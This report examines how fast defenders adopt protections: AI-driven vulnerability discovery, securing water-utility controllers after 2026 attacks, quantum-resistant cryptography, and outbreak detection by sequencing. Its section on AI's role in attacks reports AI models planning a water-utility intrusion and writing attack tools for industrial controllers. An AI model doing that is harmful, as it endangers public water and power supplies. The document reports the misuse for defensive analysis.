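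Whether equal acceleration helps the defender again depends on what accelerates. If AI doubles $f$, $w$ and $g$, the left side of the condition quadruples while the right side doubles, so the defender gains. If attackers can also steal twice as much per day, both sides quadruple and the defender gains nothing. All the numbers are illustrative. Even a defender who could deter the attacker may find it cheaper to accept some break-ins.

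Majumdar and Chavan also consider whether testing can ever be complete. Suppose there are $n$ possible attacks, each undiscovered attack has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of being found in each round of tests, and repairs always work and are permanent. The probability that any attack remains after $t$ rounds is then at most $n(1-\epsilon)^t$. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance per round, about 230 rounds are enough for 99% certainty that none remain. But if new features keep adding possible attacks, testers can eventually deal with each one and still always have others left.

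### Does the pool run dry?

Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether undiscovered flaws are sparse or dense. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026), the security expert Dan Geer argued that each repair leaves attackers noticeably less to find if flaws are sparse, but hardly matters if they are dense.

Older studies give conflicting evidence on whether the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks over time. Ozment and Schechter followed the OpenBSD operating system for seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws in its original code became less frequent. Rescorla found that people kept discovering flaws in two web server programs at a roughly constant rate.

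Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos believe they have settled the matter with a program that contains infinitely many flaws. Each time it runs, it writes a new module with five more, so after $n$ runs there are $11+5n$. The proof shows that a program can keep producing flaws, but it does not rule out that ordinary software might run out of them. In Faghani's terms, their program is a system in which $\eta$ never falls to zero. They also note that attackers exploit fewer than 6% of published flaws, so defenders do not need to find every flaw to make attacks much rarer.

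Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET gives the optimistic case in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. AI could work through the huge stock of old software, and developers could use the same tools to remove flaws from new software before release. Discoveries would then peak and decline. Anscombe admits that this may be "misplaced optimism", but such a decline is consistent with the pool equation if $\eta$ is small.

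Draining the pool is not enough by itself if attackers search faster too. Let defenders find a share $\lambda_d$ of the pool each month and attackers a share $\lambda_a$, and suppose AI multiplies both by $k$. The pool eventually shrinks to $1/k$ of its former size, but attackers search what is left $k$ times as fast. They still find

$$\eta\,\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_d+\lambda_a}$$

flaws a month before defenders do, just as they did before AI. To lower that number permanently, developers have to introduce fewer flaws or defenders have to search harder than attackers.

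There is some evidence of both. The share of Android's flaws that involve memory errors, a common and dangerous kind, fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 as Google adopted programming languages that prevent them. In 2026, the number of flaws that vendors and projects published in their own software grew 2.8-fold, while the number published by outsiders grew 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI flaw discovery so far. But AI also lets people write much more software, which could raise $\eta$ even if each line of code is safer.

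A rise in discoveries cannot show whether the pool will drain, because the pool equation predicts an initial surge either way. Other measurements would be more informative.

| Measurement | If the pool is draining | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found when the same tool searches the same product again, with the same effort | Fewer each year | About as many |
| Serious flaws that are more than ten years old | A surge, then a decline | A continuing supply, or new flaws in their place |
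| Flaws found in each new release during its first year | Fewer | As many or more |
| Overlap between independent searches | Grows | Stays small |

Researchers can estimate the size of the pool of flaws from the overlap between teams' findings, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. If two independent teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws in the same program, with $b$ in common, the total is about $n_1n_2/b$. For example, if each team finds 300 flaws and 30 are common to both, the total is about 3,000. However, AI tools tend to notice similar things, which increases the overlap and makes the pool look smaller than it is. In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. Researchers can infer little about the pool's size from one such collision, but they could learn a lot by counting collisions regularly.

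The CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, gained 89,749 entries between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. From July to October, researchers reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues see no sign yet that the supply of undiscovered flaws is running out, although outside the Linux kernel they know the age of only 2 to 3% of flaws.

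Better tools also keep increasing the number of flaws that people can find. A team at Arizona State University, whose work Anscombe describes, found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models. It found about 600 after improving the models' workflow, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known flaws. By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could report them. If it had kept using the first set-up, it might have seen discoveries slow down and concluded that the kernel had few flaws left.

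To tell whether more flaws are being found because tools have improved or because there are more flaws to find, researchers need to know which tool made each discovery. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the CVE entries in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, and most name no tool. Researchers also need figures on the flaws that remain unfixed. The median time from report to repair at the Zero Day Initiative, a large disclosure programme, was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. That median covers only the flaws that vendors fixed, so it could stay the same while the number of unfixed flaws grew.

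*Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) estimates an organisation's patching capacity from the dates on which it discovered and patched each flaw. With that estimate and a count of new findings, a security team could calculate its own critical speed-up before buying an AI tool to search for more flaws.

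## Hardening power, water and other long-lived systems

Water plants, power stations and factories often cannot use spare patching capacity, because they have no patch to install or cannot stop a machine for long enough to install one. They depend on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that open valves, run pumps and dose chemicals. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from the office computers that handle email and billing.

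### Why controllers are hard to patch

Much operational technology is decades old. In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), Mike Searight, who used to run computing for the city of Waco, Texas, says that the manufacturer has to certify a fix and the utility may have to take the plant offline. He also says, "Sometimes, no fix exists." Certification takes time because a controller that behaves slightly differently after an update could overdose a chemical or burst a pipe. The manufacturer may also have dropped the product or gone out of business.

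A fully patched controller can still be insecure. Many industrial protocols don't check who is sending a command, so anyone who can connect to a device that uses one can operate it. These protocols date from a time when only the plant's own staff could reach the wiring.

The lasting remedy is new equipment, which arrives slowly if owners wait for the old equipment to wear out. Suppose that controllers last $T$ years and that their ages are evenly spread. The share of old controllers still in use $t$ years after a secure model replaces them on the market is

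$$1-\frac{t}{T}.$$

With a 20-year service life, 97.5% of the old controllers are still running after six months, and it takes 19 years for that share to fall to 5%. This decline starts only when manufacturers stop selling the insecure model. A plant that buys one in 2029 may still be using it in 2049.

### The attacks on American water systems

In July 2026, attackers disrupted water systems across the United States without needing an unpatchable flaw. The FBI and Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes how they connected to Rockwell controllers over the open internet, then changed the passwords and network addresses so that operators could no longer monitor their equipment and sometimes could not control it. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can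 let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The town used stored water while workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. Cyberattacks targeted more than 30 Minnesota water systems. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their water running by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*.

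Nationally, attackers targeted more than 100 exposed systems in at least 12 states in July, according to a CISA count reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CISA said none of the attacks caused significant disruption. That depends on what counts as significant, because an earlier CISA alert (2026) says the activity had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

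In November 2023 an Iranian-affiliated group began a campaign similar to the Minnesota attacks. It compromised at least 75 devices, including one at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. On 7 April 2026, the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and US Treasury published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, which urges owners to take controllers off the open internet, an old and inexpensive defence. The Minnesota attacks began 110 days later, 32 months after the start of the first campaign. Officials suspect Iran, though by mid-August the government had not formally blamed anyone.

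So the service life of the equipment does not explain this failure. Disconnecting a controller takes far less time than replacing it, but the owner first has to know that it is connected. Even utilities with mature security can have cellular modems they don't know about. CISA warns that operators, vendors and contractors have installed modems that are not in any records and may not show up in routine scans.

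### Inspections and a withdrawn rule

Few American water utilities have shown that they meet basic requirements. In May 2024 the EPA said that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating a 2018 law on risk assessments and emergency plans. Some had never changed default passwords. The inspected systems were not a random sample, and some violations concerned missing paperwork, so the figure does not measure how many utilities attackers could break into. In November 2024 the EPA's inspector general published the results of a narrower test, which checked 1,062 large systems for weaknesses visible from the outside. It found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them (9%), which serve about 27 million people.

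The 2018 law covers only systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so it does not apply to a town the size of Braham. In March 2023 the EPA tried a broader approach and told states to check cybersecurity during their regular sanitary inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations sued, and a court suspended the policy in July. The EPA withdrew it in October, a month before the Aliquippa attack.

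The policy could hardly have prevented that attack, but it might have reduced the damage in 2026. States inspect most community water systems at least once every three years, so inspectors would have visited most of them before July 2026. They might still have overlooked an undocumented modem, but such checks are meant to find problems like an exposed controller with its factory password.

Water systems are also short of money and staff. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater. One of them, Chris Hughes, told McLaughlin it was scary to be "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water. He took part in Project Franklin, which sends volunteer security experts to rural utilities. Its co-founder Jake Braun, a former White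 House official, says charity cannot fund this forever and the federal government will have to take over.

Federal help has become less certain. Sabin reports cuts to cybersecurity resources and doubts about grants to state and local governments (*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, 2026). In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky call for federal support that would strengthen large utilities and give small ones hands-on help. This distinction makes sense because a utility with two operators may have nobody who can carry out written advice.

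### Protection without replacement

Owners can protect old equipment in several ways while they wait to replace it. The times below are rough estimates for a single site whose staff already know what equipment they have.

| Stopgap | Time needed | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect controllers from the internet | Hours to days | Routes through the office network or a contractor's laptop |
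| Change passwords and lock the controller's program | Minutes to hours | Protocols that ignore passwords; malicious changes made earlier |
| Segment the network | Weeks to months | Permitted connections, and everything within one segment |
| Operate by hand | Immediate, if staff have practised | Processes too fast or too widespread for the staff available |
| Keep clean backups and spare parts | Days for backups, sometimes years for parts | The original weakness, once the same model is running again |

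Owners can disconnect systems quickly if somebody tells them exactly what is exposed. In October 2024 Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that anyone with a web browser could reach nearly 400 control screens at American water facilities. It gave the list to the EPA and to the company that made the software. Owners secured 24% of the screens within nine days, and by May 2025 fewer than 6% were still exposed. At a constant nine-day rate, the median time to secure a screen would be about 23 days. In the timing model, that median and a six-month buffer leave 0.4% of systems exposed, compared with 97.5% when owners wait for equipment to wear out.

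The July victims had received general advice rather than a notice about their own equipment, which may partly explain why they were still exposed. But the Censys case was unusually easy because all the screens ran the same company's software. Hidden modems from many suppliers are harder to trace to an owner.

Disconnecting these systems also removes remote access, which lets a few people watch pumps and tanks spread over a wide area. Without it, someone has to drive to each site. A secure gateway preserves remote access but needs money and upkeep. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, left the technology out of his own system because keeping it secure would take too much money, time and expertise.

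Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks changes to their program. Turning it takes a moment, but the FBI and EPA warn operators to check the program first, because the switch also locks in any changes an attacker has already made. If the attacker made those changes months ago, the latest backup may contain them too, so a utility needs an older copy it knows is clean.

Segmentation takes longer because staff have to learn which connections the plant uses before they block the others. Blocking the wrong one can cut off an alarm or a pump. Segmentation is still much faster than replacing every controller, and one gateway can protect many old devices.

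Manual operation limits the damage after other defences fail. It worked in Braham because the failure was obvious and the town had stored water. An attacker who hides the failure is more dangerous, because staff who see normal readings have no reason to take over by hand. In some of the attacks described in the July update to the April advisory, altered programs disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone noticing.

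Operators have less time to respond to an attack on a power grid than to one on a water system, because a full water tower can supply a town for hours, while a grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. Physically damaged equipment also takes longer to restore than a locked controller. Manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more. A utility that lost one and had no spare could not recover quickly, even if it removed the attacker the same day.

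Georgetown's CSET also warns that eliminating manual controls as AI takes over tasks could make systems less resilient during attacks. A utility that removes them to save money may not notice the lost resilience until it has to operate by hand.

### AI's documented role in attacks

By late 2026 investigators had tied AI to several attacks on infrastructure, but mostly to break-ins and preparation.

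| Incident in 2026 | Documented role of AI | Damage and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, January | Planned the intrusion and wrote tools | Office network breached; control network not reached |
| US water systems, July | None reported | Lost pressure, flooding; about two hours in Braham, longer manual operation elsewhere |
| British power plant, reported in August | None reported | Four-day shutdown; no effect on wider supply |
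| Siemens controllers in the US, August | Wrote attack scripts | Reconnaissance; no damage reported |
| Swiss organisations, confirmed in November | Agents took part in five attacks, four successful | No serious disruption |

The cases with a documented AI role caused little or no physical disruption, while the two that interrupted operations have no reported AI role. This is weak evidence that AI is harmless to infrastructure, because investigators can seldom see how an attacker prepared. The Monterrey case is an exception, because the industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 of the attacker's files, most of them scripts that AI had written. Investigators would not find comparable evidence on a controller with a changed password. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and built tools, while OpenAI's GPT models did analytical work.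 The attacker got into the utility's office network but tried and failed to reach the equipment that runs the water system, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*.

The attackers behind the July attacks may also have used the AI-written scripts, but the public evidence does not establish this. News coverage has sometimes linked the two. Sabin, for example, writes that the scripts targeted a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. However, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) concerns Siemens controllers, and at the end of July the FBI had seen the lock-outs only on Rockwell controllers.

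The Siemens advisory is still a serious warning. The five agencies judge that the attackers were probably studying their targets to disrupt them later, and that AI had greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to write working tools. Attackers used to need the device itself or long study of its manuals. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that this was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". Proctor has a commercial interest in such warnings, but his point holds because an attacker who can already read and write a controller's memory has overcome most of the technical difficulty.

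Laboratory results suggest the same. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that by October, new research had found that AI was getting better at hacking these systems.

Real break-ins are also becoming more common. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that two of the four successful attacks in Switzerland hit critical infrastructure. Antipov's *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры. Швейцария впервые официально признала успешные взломы* (2026) adds that there were no serious disruptions but that the authorities expect more attacks. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks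 on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that CISA has responded to "numerous" American incidents, some at infrastructure organisations, involving tools that let AI agents automate stages of an attack, though it has not given an exact number.

### Replacing the world's encryption

The move to quantum-resistant cryptography shows how long a replacement takes even when nearly everyone agrees it is necessary. Most secure connections and software updates rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody had such a machine, so defenders had decades of warning.

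| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Shor publishes the attack |
| 2016 | The US standards agency NIST asks for replacement algorithms |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes its first three standards |
| October 2025 | More than half of human web traffic to the network company Cloudflare uses quantum-resistant key exchange |
| January 2027 | US deadline for new purchases for national security systems, with exceptions |
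| 2028 | UK deadline for organisations to find what needs replacing and make a plan |
| 2030–31 | EU deadline for high-risk uses, then the UK deadline for top priorities |
| 2035 | UK deadline for complete migration, and the general US target |

The later dates are the ones governments had set by the end of 2025. Choosing the algorithms took eight years, and installing them is supposed to take another eleven. The migration is an unusually clean test of adoption lag because the threat was forecast, the defence now exists, and most of the remaining delay is deployment. The test is imperfect because nobody knows when a capable quantum computer will arrive, and an owner who waits may be betting on a late date rather than neglecting the problem.

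That date can also move closer without a better machine. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google reduced the estimate to under a million, mainly by using better methods. Better algorithms similarly reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability in AI.

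For secret information, the deadline is earlier than it looks, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years that information has to stay secret, $y$ the years needed to replace the encryption, and $z$ the years until a capable quantum computer exists. Some secrets will leak if

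$$x+y>z.$$

An organisation that finishes at the end of 2035 needs about nine more years. If its messages must stay secret for ten years after that, it is safe only if no such computer exists before the end of 2045. In the timing model, recording traffic brings $L$ forward by $x$ years.

Web traffic changed quickly because a few companies control most browsers and large networks, and they switched on the new key exchange through automatic updates. Cloudflare's figure covers only connections to its own network, and only key exchange, which keeps messages secret. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or an update, have changed much more slowly.

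Signatures are the harder problem for industrial equipment. A controller may check a signature before it accepts new software, so an attacker who can forge one could install a malicious program. Recording old traffic does not help an attacker forge signatures, so $x$ is zero, but $y$ can be the whole life of the device. A controller installed in 2026 that lasts 20 years and cannot be updated to use a new signature method will stay vulnerable until 2046, eleven years after the final deadline. A signature under one of the new standards is 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for a common older kind. Some small devices cannot simply be updated, because the longer signatures may not fit in their memory or messages.

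The new algorithms could fail too. In July 2022 NIST kept the algorithm SIKE under consideration as a future standard. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The algorithms NIST chose as standards rest on different mathematics, but AI models that are good at mathematics could find the next such attack sooner, and defenders would then have far less warning than they have had with Shor's algorithm. Equipment whose owner can change algorithms through a software update would be much easier to protect in that case, while equipment with the algorithm fixed in its hardware would need replacing a second time.

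## Detecting outbreaks early

A new disease can spread for months before anyone recognises it, and until then nobody can isolate patients or start work on a vaccine. Biosurveillance is the routine monitoring of people, wastewater, animals or air for signs of an outbreak, and it involves two delays that give an outbreak time to grow. A system already in operation needs days or weeks to turn a sample into a warning. Governments can also take years to build such a system after researchers have shown that it works, and only this second delay is adoption lag.

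### What a delay costs

If infections double every $d$ days, a delay of $x$ days multiplies them by

$$2^{x/d}.$$

The original strain of Covid-19 doubled about every three days, according to SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection*. At that rate, a two-week delay in detection multiplies infections by $2^{14/3}$, or about 25, so 400 infections become 10,000. A one-week delay multiplies them by about five. This growth rate holds only early in an outbreak, before people change their behaviour or many become immune.

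Slower diseases are more forgiving. If infections double every 30 days, a two-week delay adds only 38%.

By the same formula, a test sensitive enough to detect an outbreak at a tenth of the size detects it $d\log_2 10$ days earlier, which is about ten days when $d$ is three. Getting results ten days sooner would help just as much.

### Clinics, sewage and airports

The oldest method of detecting outbreaks relies on doctors to notice and report unusual illness. A laboratory can often identify a known disease within a day or two, but first the patient has to feel ill, see a doctor and get the right test. A virus that spreads for a long time before it causes symptoms, as HIV does, could infect a large part of the population before doctors noticed.

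Doctors can also recognise a disease without realising that it has changed. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* describes an outbreak of mpox that began in September 2023. Scientists took four months to identify the strain as a new one, clade Ib, and the first validated test for it appeared in August 2024. SecureBio, a non-profit that develops sequencing for biosurveillance, argues that sequencing would have avoided these delays, but it could have done so only if somebody had already been sequencing samples in the part of the Democratic Republic of Congo where the outbreak started.

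Wastewater testing can detect an outbreak without anyone having to see a doctor. Most programmes use PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates the tests. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time from collecting a sample to uploading the result fell from 14 days in 2022 to 7 days in 2023 and 2024. Laboratories usually finished the test within two or three days, so most of the remaining time was spent on reporting. Automatic uploads would make reporting faster, but only ten health departments had them by the end of 2024.

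PCR detects only targets chosen in advance, and the CDC system accepted 31 targets by 2024. The system also misses homes not connected to a monitored sewer.

Metagenomic sequencing can detect pathogens without a list of which ones to look for. A machine reads short fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software compares these fragments, called reads, with known genomes. Software can also flag reads that join pieces of genetic material not normally found together, a possible sign of engineering. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes one case in which the flagged reads came from a harmless engineered virus from vaccine research near a sampling site.

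Human viruses are hard to sequence from sewage because they make up a tiny part of its genetic material, most of which comes from bacteria. Respiratory viruses are especially scarce. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found that even 300 million pairs of reads per sample did not cover viral genomes well enough to track variants reliably. The reads did show which viruses were present, but PCR could do that for much less money.

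Sequencing is also slow so far. In March 2026 CASPER, a coalition of laboratories, told a local health partner about measles seven days after collecting the sample. SecureBio (2026) reports that this was CASPER's fastest result yet, and that the coalition hopes to reach five days and eventually three. An earlier CASPER detection came from a single measles case in an area of more than a million people, but nobody has yet worked out how many other cases the network missed.

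Testing at airports can catch diseases arriving from abroad. The CDC's traveller programme collects nasal swabs from passengers and wastewater from aircraft, and has also tried sampling the air in terminals. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 98% of air samples contained the Covid-19 virus and 17% contained influenza A. The influenza results rose and fell with national clinical data, but the Covid-19 results did not track the other measures, perhaps because nearly every sample was positive. Sampling travellers does little to detect an outbreak that starts at home, at least until it has spread to people who fly.

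### How much sequencing is enough

The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), now called SecureBio Detection, has produced the most detailed estimates of what it would take to find a new virus in sewage. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each virus.

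Suppose a laboratory sequences $n$ reads a week. If a share $i$ of the population catches the virus that week, about $nBi$ of the reads will come from it, where $B$ depends on the virus, the sewer and the laboratory's methods. Adding up the weeks gives $nBc$ viral reads, where $c$ is cumulative incidence, the share of people infected so far. To collect $K$ viral reads by then, the laboratory needs

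$$n \approx \frac{K}{Bc}.$$

Grimm and colleagues mostly set $K$ at 100. In the most favourable study, $B$ for the Covid-19 virus was about $2.4\times10^{-5}$, so detecting it at 1% cumulative incidence would require about 420 million reads a week, compared with 260 billion in the least favourable study. Detecting it at 0.01% would require a hundred times as many reads in either case.

| Virus similar to | Yearly cost per site, detection at 1% | Yearly cost per site, detection at 0.01% |
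|---|---|---|
| Norovirus | $52,000–141,000 | $141,000–5.9 million |
| Covid-19 virus | $144,000–11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Covid-19 virus, with enrichment | $69,000–101,000 | $69,000–287,000 |

Enrichment uses molecular probes to pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. It makes detection far cheaper, but mainly for viruses that the probes match, so it gives up some of sequencing's advantage over PCR. The ranges are wide because results differed a lot between studies, and only two studies tried enrichment.

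In 2025 the NAO put the price of sequencing at under $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of its figure two years earlier. But it estimated that detecting a virus shed like influenza A before about 2% of people had caught it would typically take three of the largest runs on a modern sequencing machine every week. That is roughly 75 billion read pairs a week, or nearly $4 million a year at $1,000 per billion. The NAO had a one-year grant of $3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy to work towards this.

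Detecting a fast-spreading virus once 2% of people have been infected is late. If infections double every three days and test results take seven days, the 2% infected when the sample is taken will have grown to about 10% when the warning arrives. The 2% also includes only people whose sewage the network monitors. If the outbreak began in another city, many more people there might already have been infected.

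The NAO is mainly concerned about a "stealth" virus that spreads without early symptoms. If infections doubled every 30 days, they would grow by less than a fifth during a week's wait, whereas clinics might not notice the virus for years. Sequencing sewage therefore seems most valuable for the outbreaks that doctors are worst at finding. Clinics may well be first to detect a fast, severe disease.

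Nasal swabs could work better than wastewater for detecting respiratory viruses, because they contain much less unrelated genetic material. SecureBio's modelling suggests that sequencing pooled swabs would be 10 to 100 times as sensitive as sequencing wastewater, which would reveal an outbreak 10 to 20 days earlier if infections doubled every three days. Its Boston programme had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March 2026, but collecting them requires staff to go out and ask people for samples.

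Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes swabbing travellers at 20 American airports for $44 million a year, and estimates that this would detect a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers. Results would take about a day. The estimate comes from a simulation, and the share of air travellers infected may differ greatly from the share infected in the country as a whole.

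### Pilots and routine coverage

Most outbreak detection systems in routine use in 2026 screen for known diseases. Sequencing to detect unknown ones is still at the pilot stage, though some pilots have run for years.

| Programme | Scale | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US wastewater tests for listed pathogens | 1,871 sites in 2024, about 45% of the population | Routine |
| CASPER wastewater sequencing | 27 sites in nine states, 13 million people | Pilot, mainly philanthropic money |
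| US traveller sampling | Swabs and aircraft wastewater at international airports | Routine, but mostly targeted tests |
| Biothreat Radar, US | Sequencing at ports of entry, with results in 24 hours | Budget request |
| mSCAPE, UK | Sequencing data from patients' samples | In development |
| Australian wastewater tests | Selected sites across the country | Routine, for priority diseases |

The CASPER figures come from *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) and cover samples up to December 2025. Thirteen million people are about 4% of the US population. The network is still growing, and Lungfish (2026), a project by one of its academic partners, reports weekly sampling at 30 sites in 11 states.

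CASPER sequences about a billion read pairs per sample. If its samples resembled those in the two more favourable studies, weekly samples from one site would collect 100 reads of a new Covid-like virus by the time 0.4% to 1.7% of local people had caught it. CASPER's newer methods may do better, and an analyst might become suspicious after far fewer than 100 reads.

Temporary programmes have also tested whether sequencing can cover a large event. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes one that the wastewater company Biobot ran during the 2026 World Cup. Outside the United States, the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Wastewater Surveillance Program* (2026) concentrates on diseases such as Covid-19 and influenza. mSCAPE has aims closer to CASPER's, but uses samples from patients.

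American funding for wastewater surveillance has moved in both directions since 2025. The National Wastewater Surveillance System received more than $500 million in Covid-19 relief money between 2021 and 2024. In February 2026, a new spending law seemed to have saved it (Water Online, *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026*, 2026). Three months later, a senior CDC official told the Washington Examiner that the system was running on unspent Covid-19 funds, and Congress had still not given it dedicated money (*CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*, 2026). The later account is probably more reliable because it comes from inside the agency. Public health groups asked Congress for at least $120 million to keep the system going.

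CDC's programme for sequencing pathogens did better, receiving its first funding increase since 2023, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Applauds Congress for Supporting Science in FY26 Funding*. For 2027, CDC requested support for Biothreat Radar, even though the White House wanted to cut the discretionary budget of CDC's parent department by 12.5%. In June a House committee approved a bill that would cut CDC's budget by $1 billion, according to Rock-Torcivia's *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (2026). So the United States could start building a system for unknown pathogens while it loses parts of its system for known ones. It would need that existing system to track a new virus after sequencing had found it.

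### Bird flu in dairy cattle

The H5N1 bird flu virus spread among American dairy cows for months before anyone identified it. It then spread for most of another year before the government began testing milk nationally.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | The virus probably passes from birds to cattle in Texas |
| February 2024 | Farms in Texas, New Mexico and Kansas report an unidentified disease |
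| 25 March 2024 | A federal laboratory confirms H5N1 in a dairy cow |
| Late April 2024 | The government requires tests before milking cows cross state lines |
| September 2024 | More than 200 confirmed cases in 14 states |
| December 2024 | National milk testing begins; more than 800 herds affected in 16 states |
| December 2025 | Milk testing finds an infected herd in Wisconsin with no sick cows |

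*A mathematical model of H5N1 influenza transmission in US dairy cattle* reports the December 2023 date, which was estimated from the virus's genetics. The delay of three or four months before confirmation had partly technical causes. Infected cows often have only mild symptoms, such as giving less milk, and some have none. Nobody had ever found influenza A spreading among American cattle, so vets had little reason to test for it.

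An ordinary PCR test found the virus in milk as soon as somebody used it, so confirmation took weeks after the first reports mainly because people didn't suspect influenza. Sequencing should help in such cases because nobody has to guess the cause first.

There is a little evidence on whether wastewater sequencing would have found H5N1 in cattle before vets did. A PREreview assessment describes a study that sequenced wastewater weekly from January 2024 and found the cattle strain between March and May, no earlier than the vets. But the study shows only that the virus was detectable in wastewater, since sequencing could not find it until enough had reached the sewers being tested.

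After March the delay was mostly institutional. Laboratories had a working test, infected cows shed large amounts of virus in their milk, and dairies already pool milk from many cows, so one sample can cover a whole herd. But the April rule applied only to milking cows moved between states. Other farmers could decline to test, and many had reason to, since a positive result could disrupt their business. More than eight months passed between confirmation and the order for national milk testing. The testing started in six states and then expanded.

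Wastewater laboratories moved faster. The number of sites testing for H5 viruses rose from 25 in 2023 to 551 in 2024, because the sites, laboratories and data system were already in place and only needed a new target.

Once milk testing was running, it found infections that farmers had missed. *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus* reports that the testing identified new spillovers from wild animals in Nevada and Arizona in early 2025, then the Wisconsin herd in December. The Wisconsin cows had probably caught the virus several weeks earlier, so even routine testing left a delay. That delay was still much shorter than in 2024, and detection no longer depended on cows falling ill.

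### From a signal to a decision

Detecting an outbreak helps only if someone confirms the finding and someone with authority acts on it. *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (Center for Health Security, 2026) describes what can happen when nobody has planned for this. In 2025 a contractor sequencing American wastewater found fragments of the Covid-19 virus's spike protein alongside apparently synthetic material, and could not rule out something malicious. Health officials received a report of the finding just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and did not explain how the sample had been collected. Experts needed several days to establish that the sequence was laboratory contamination.

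False alarms will outnumber real ones in almost any system that looks for rare events. Suppose a network tests 30 sites every week, each test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and a dangerous new pathogen turns up once in 20 years. The network will have about 1.6 false alarms a year and 0.05 real ones, so 3% of alarms will be real. If the network checks each alarm with a second, independent test that has the same false alarm rate, 97% of the alarms it confirms will be real.

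Confirming a detection takes time. If infections double every three days, they would grow about fivefold during a week's wait for a fresh sample. Retesting part of the original sample is quicker, but it can repeat the error if that sample was contaminated. A network could save time by storing duplicate samples and having a second laboratory test them immediately.

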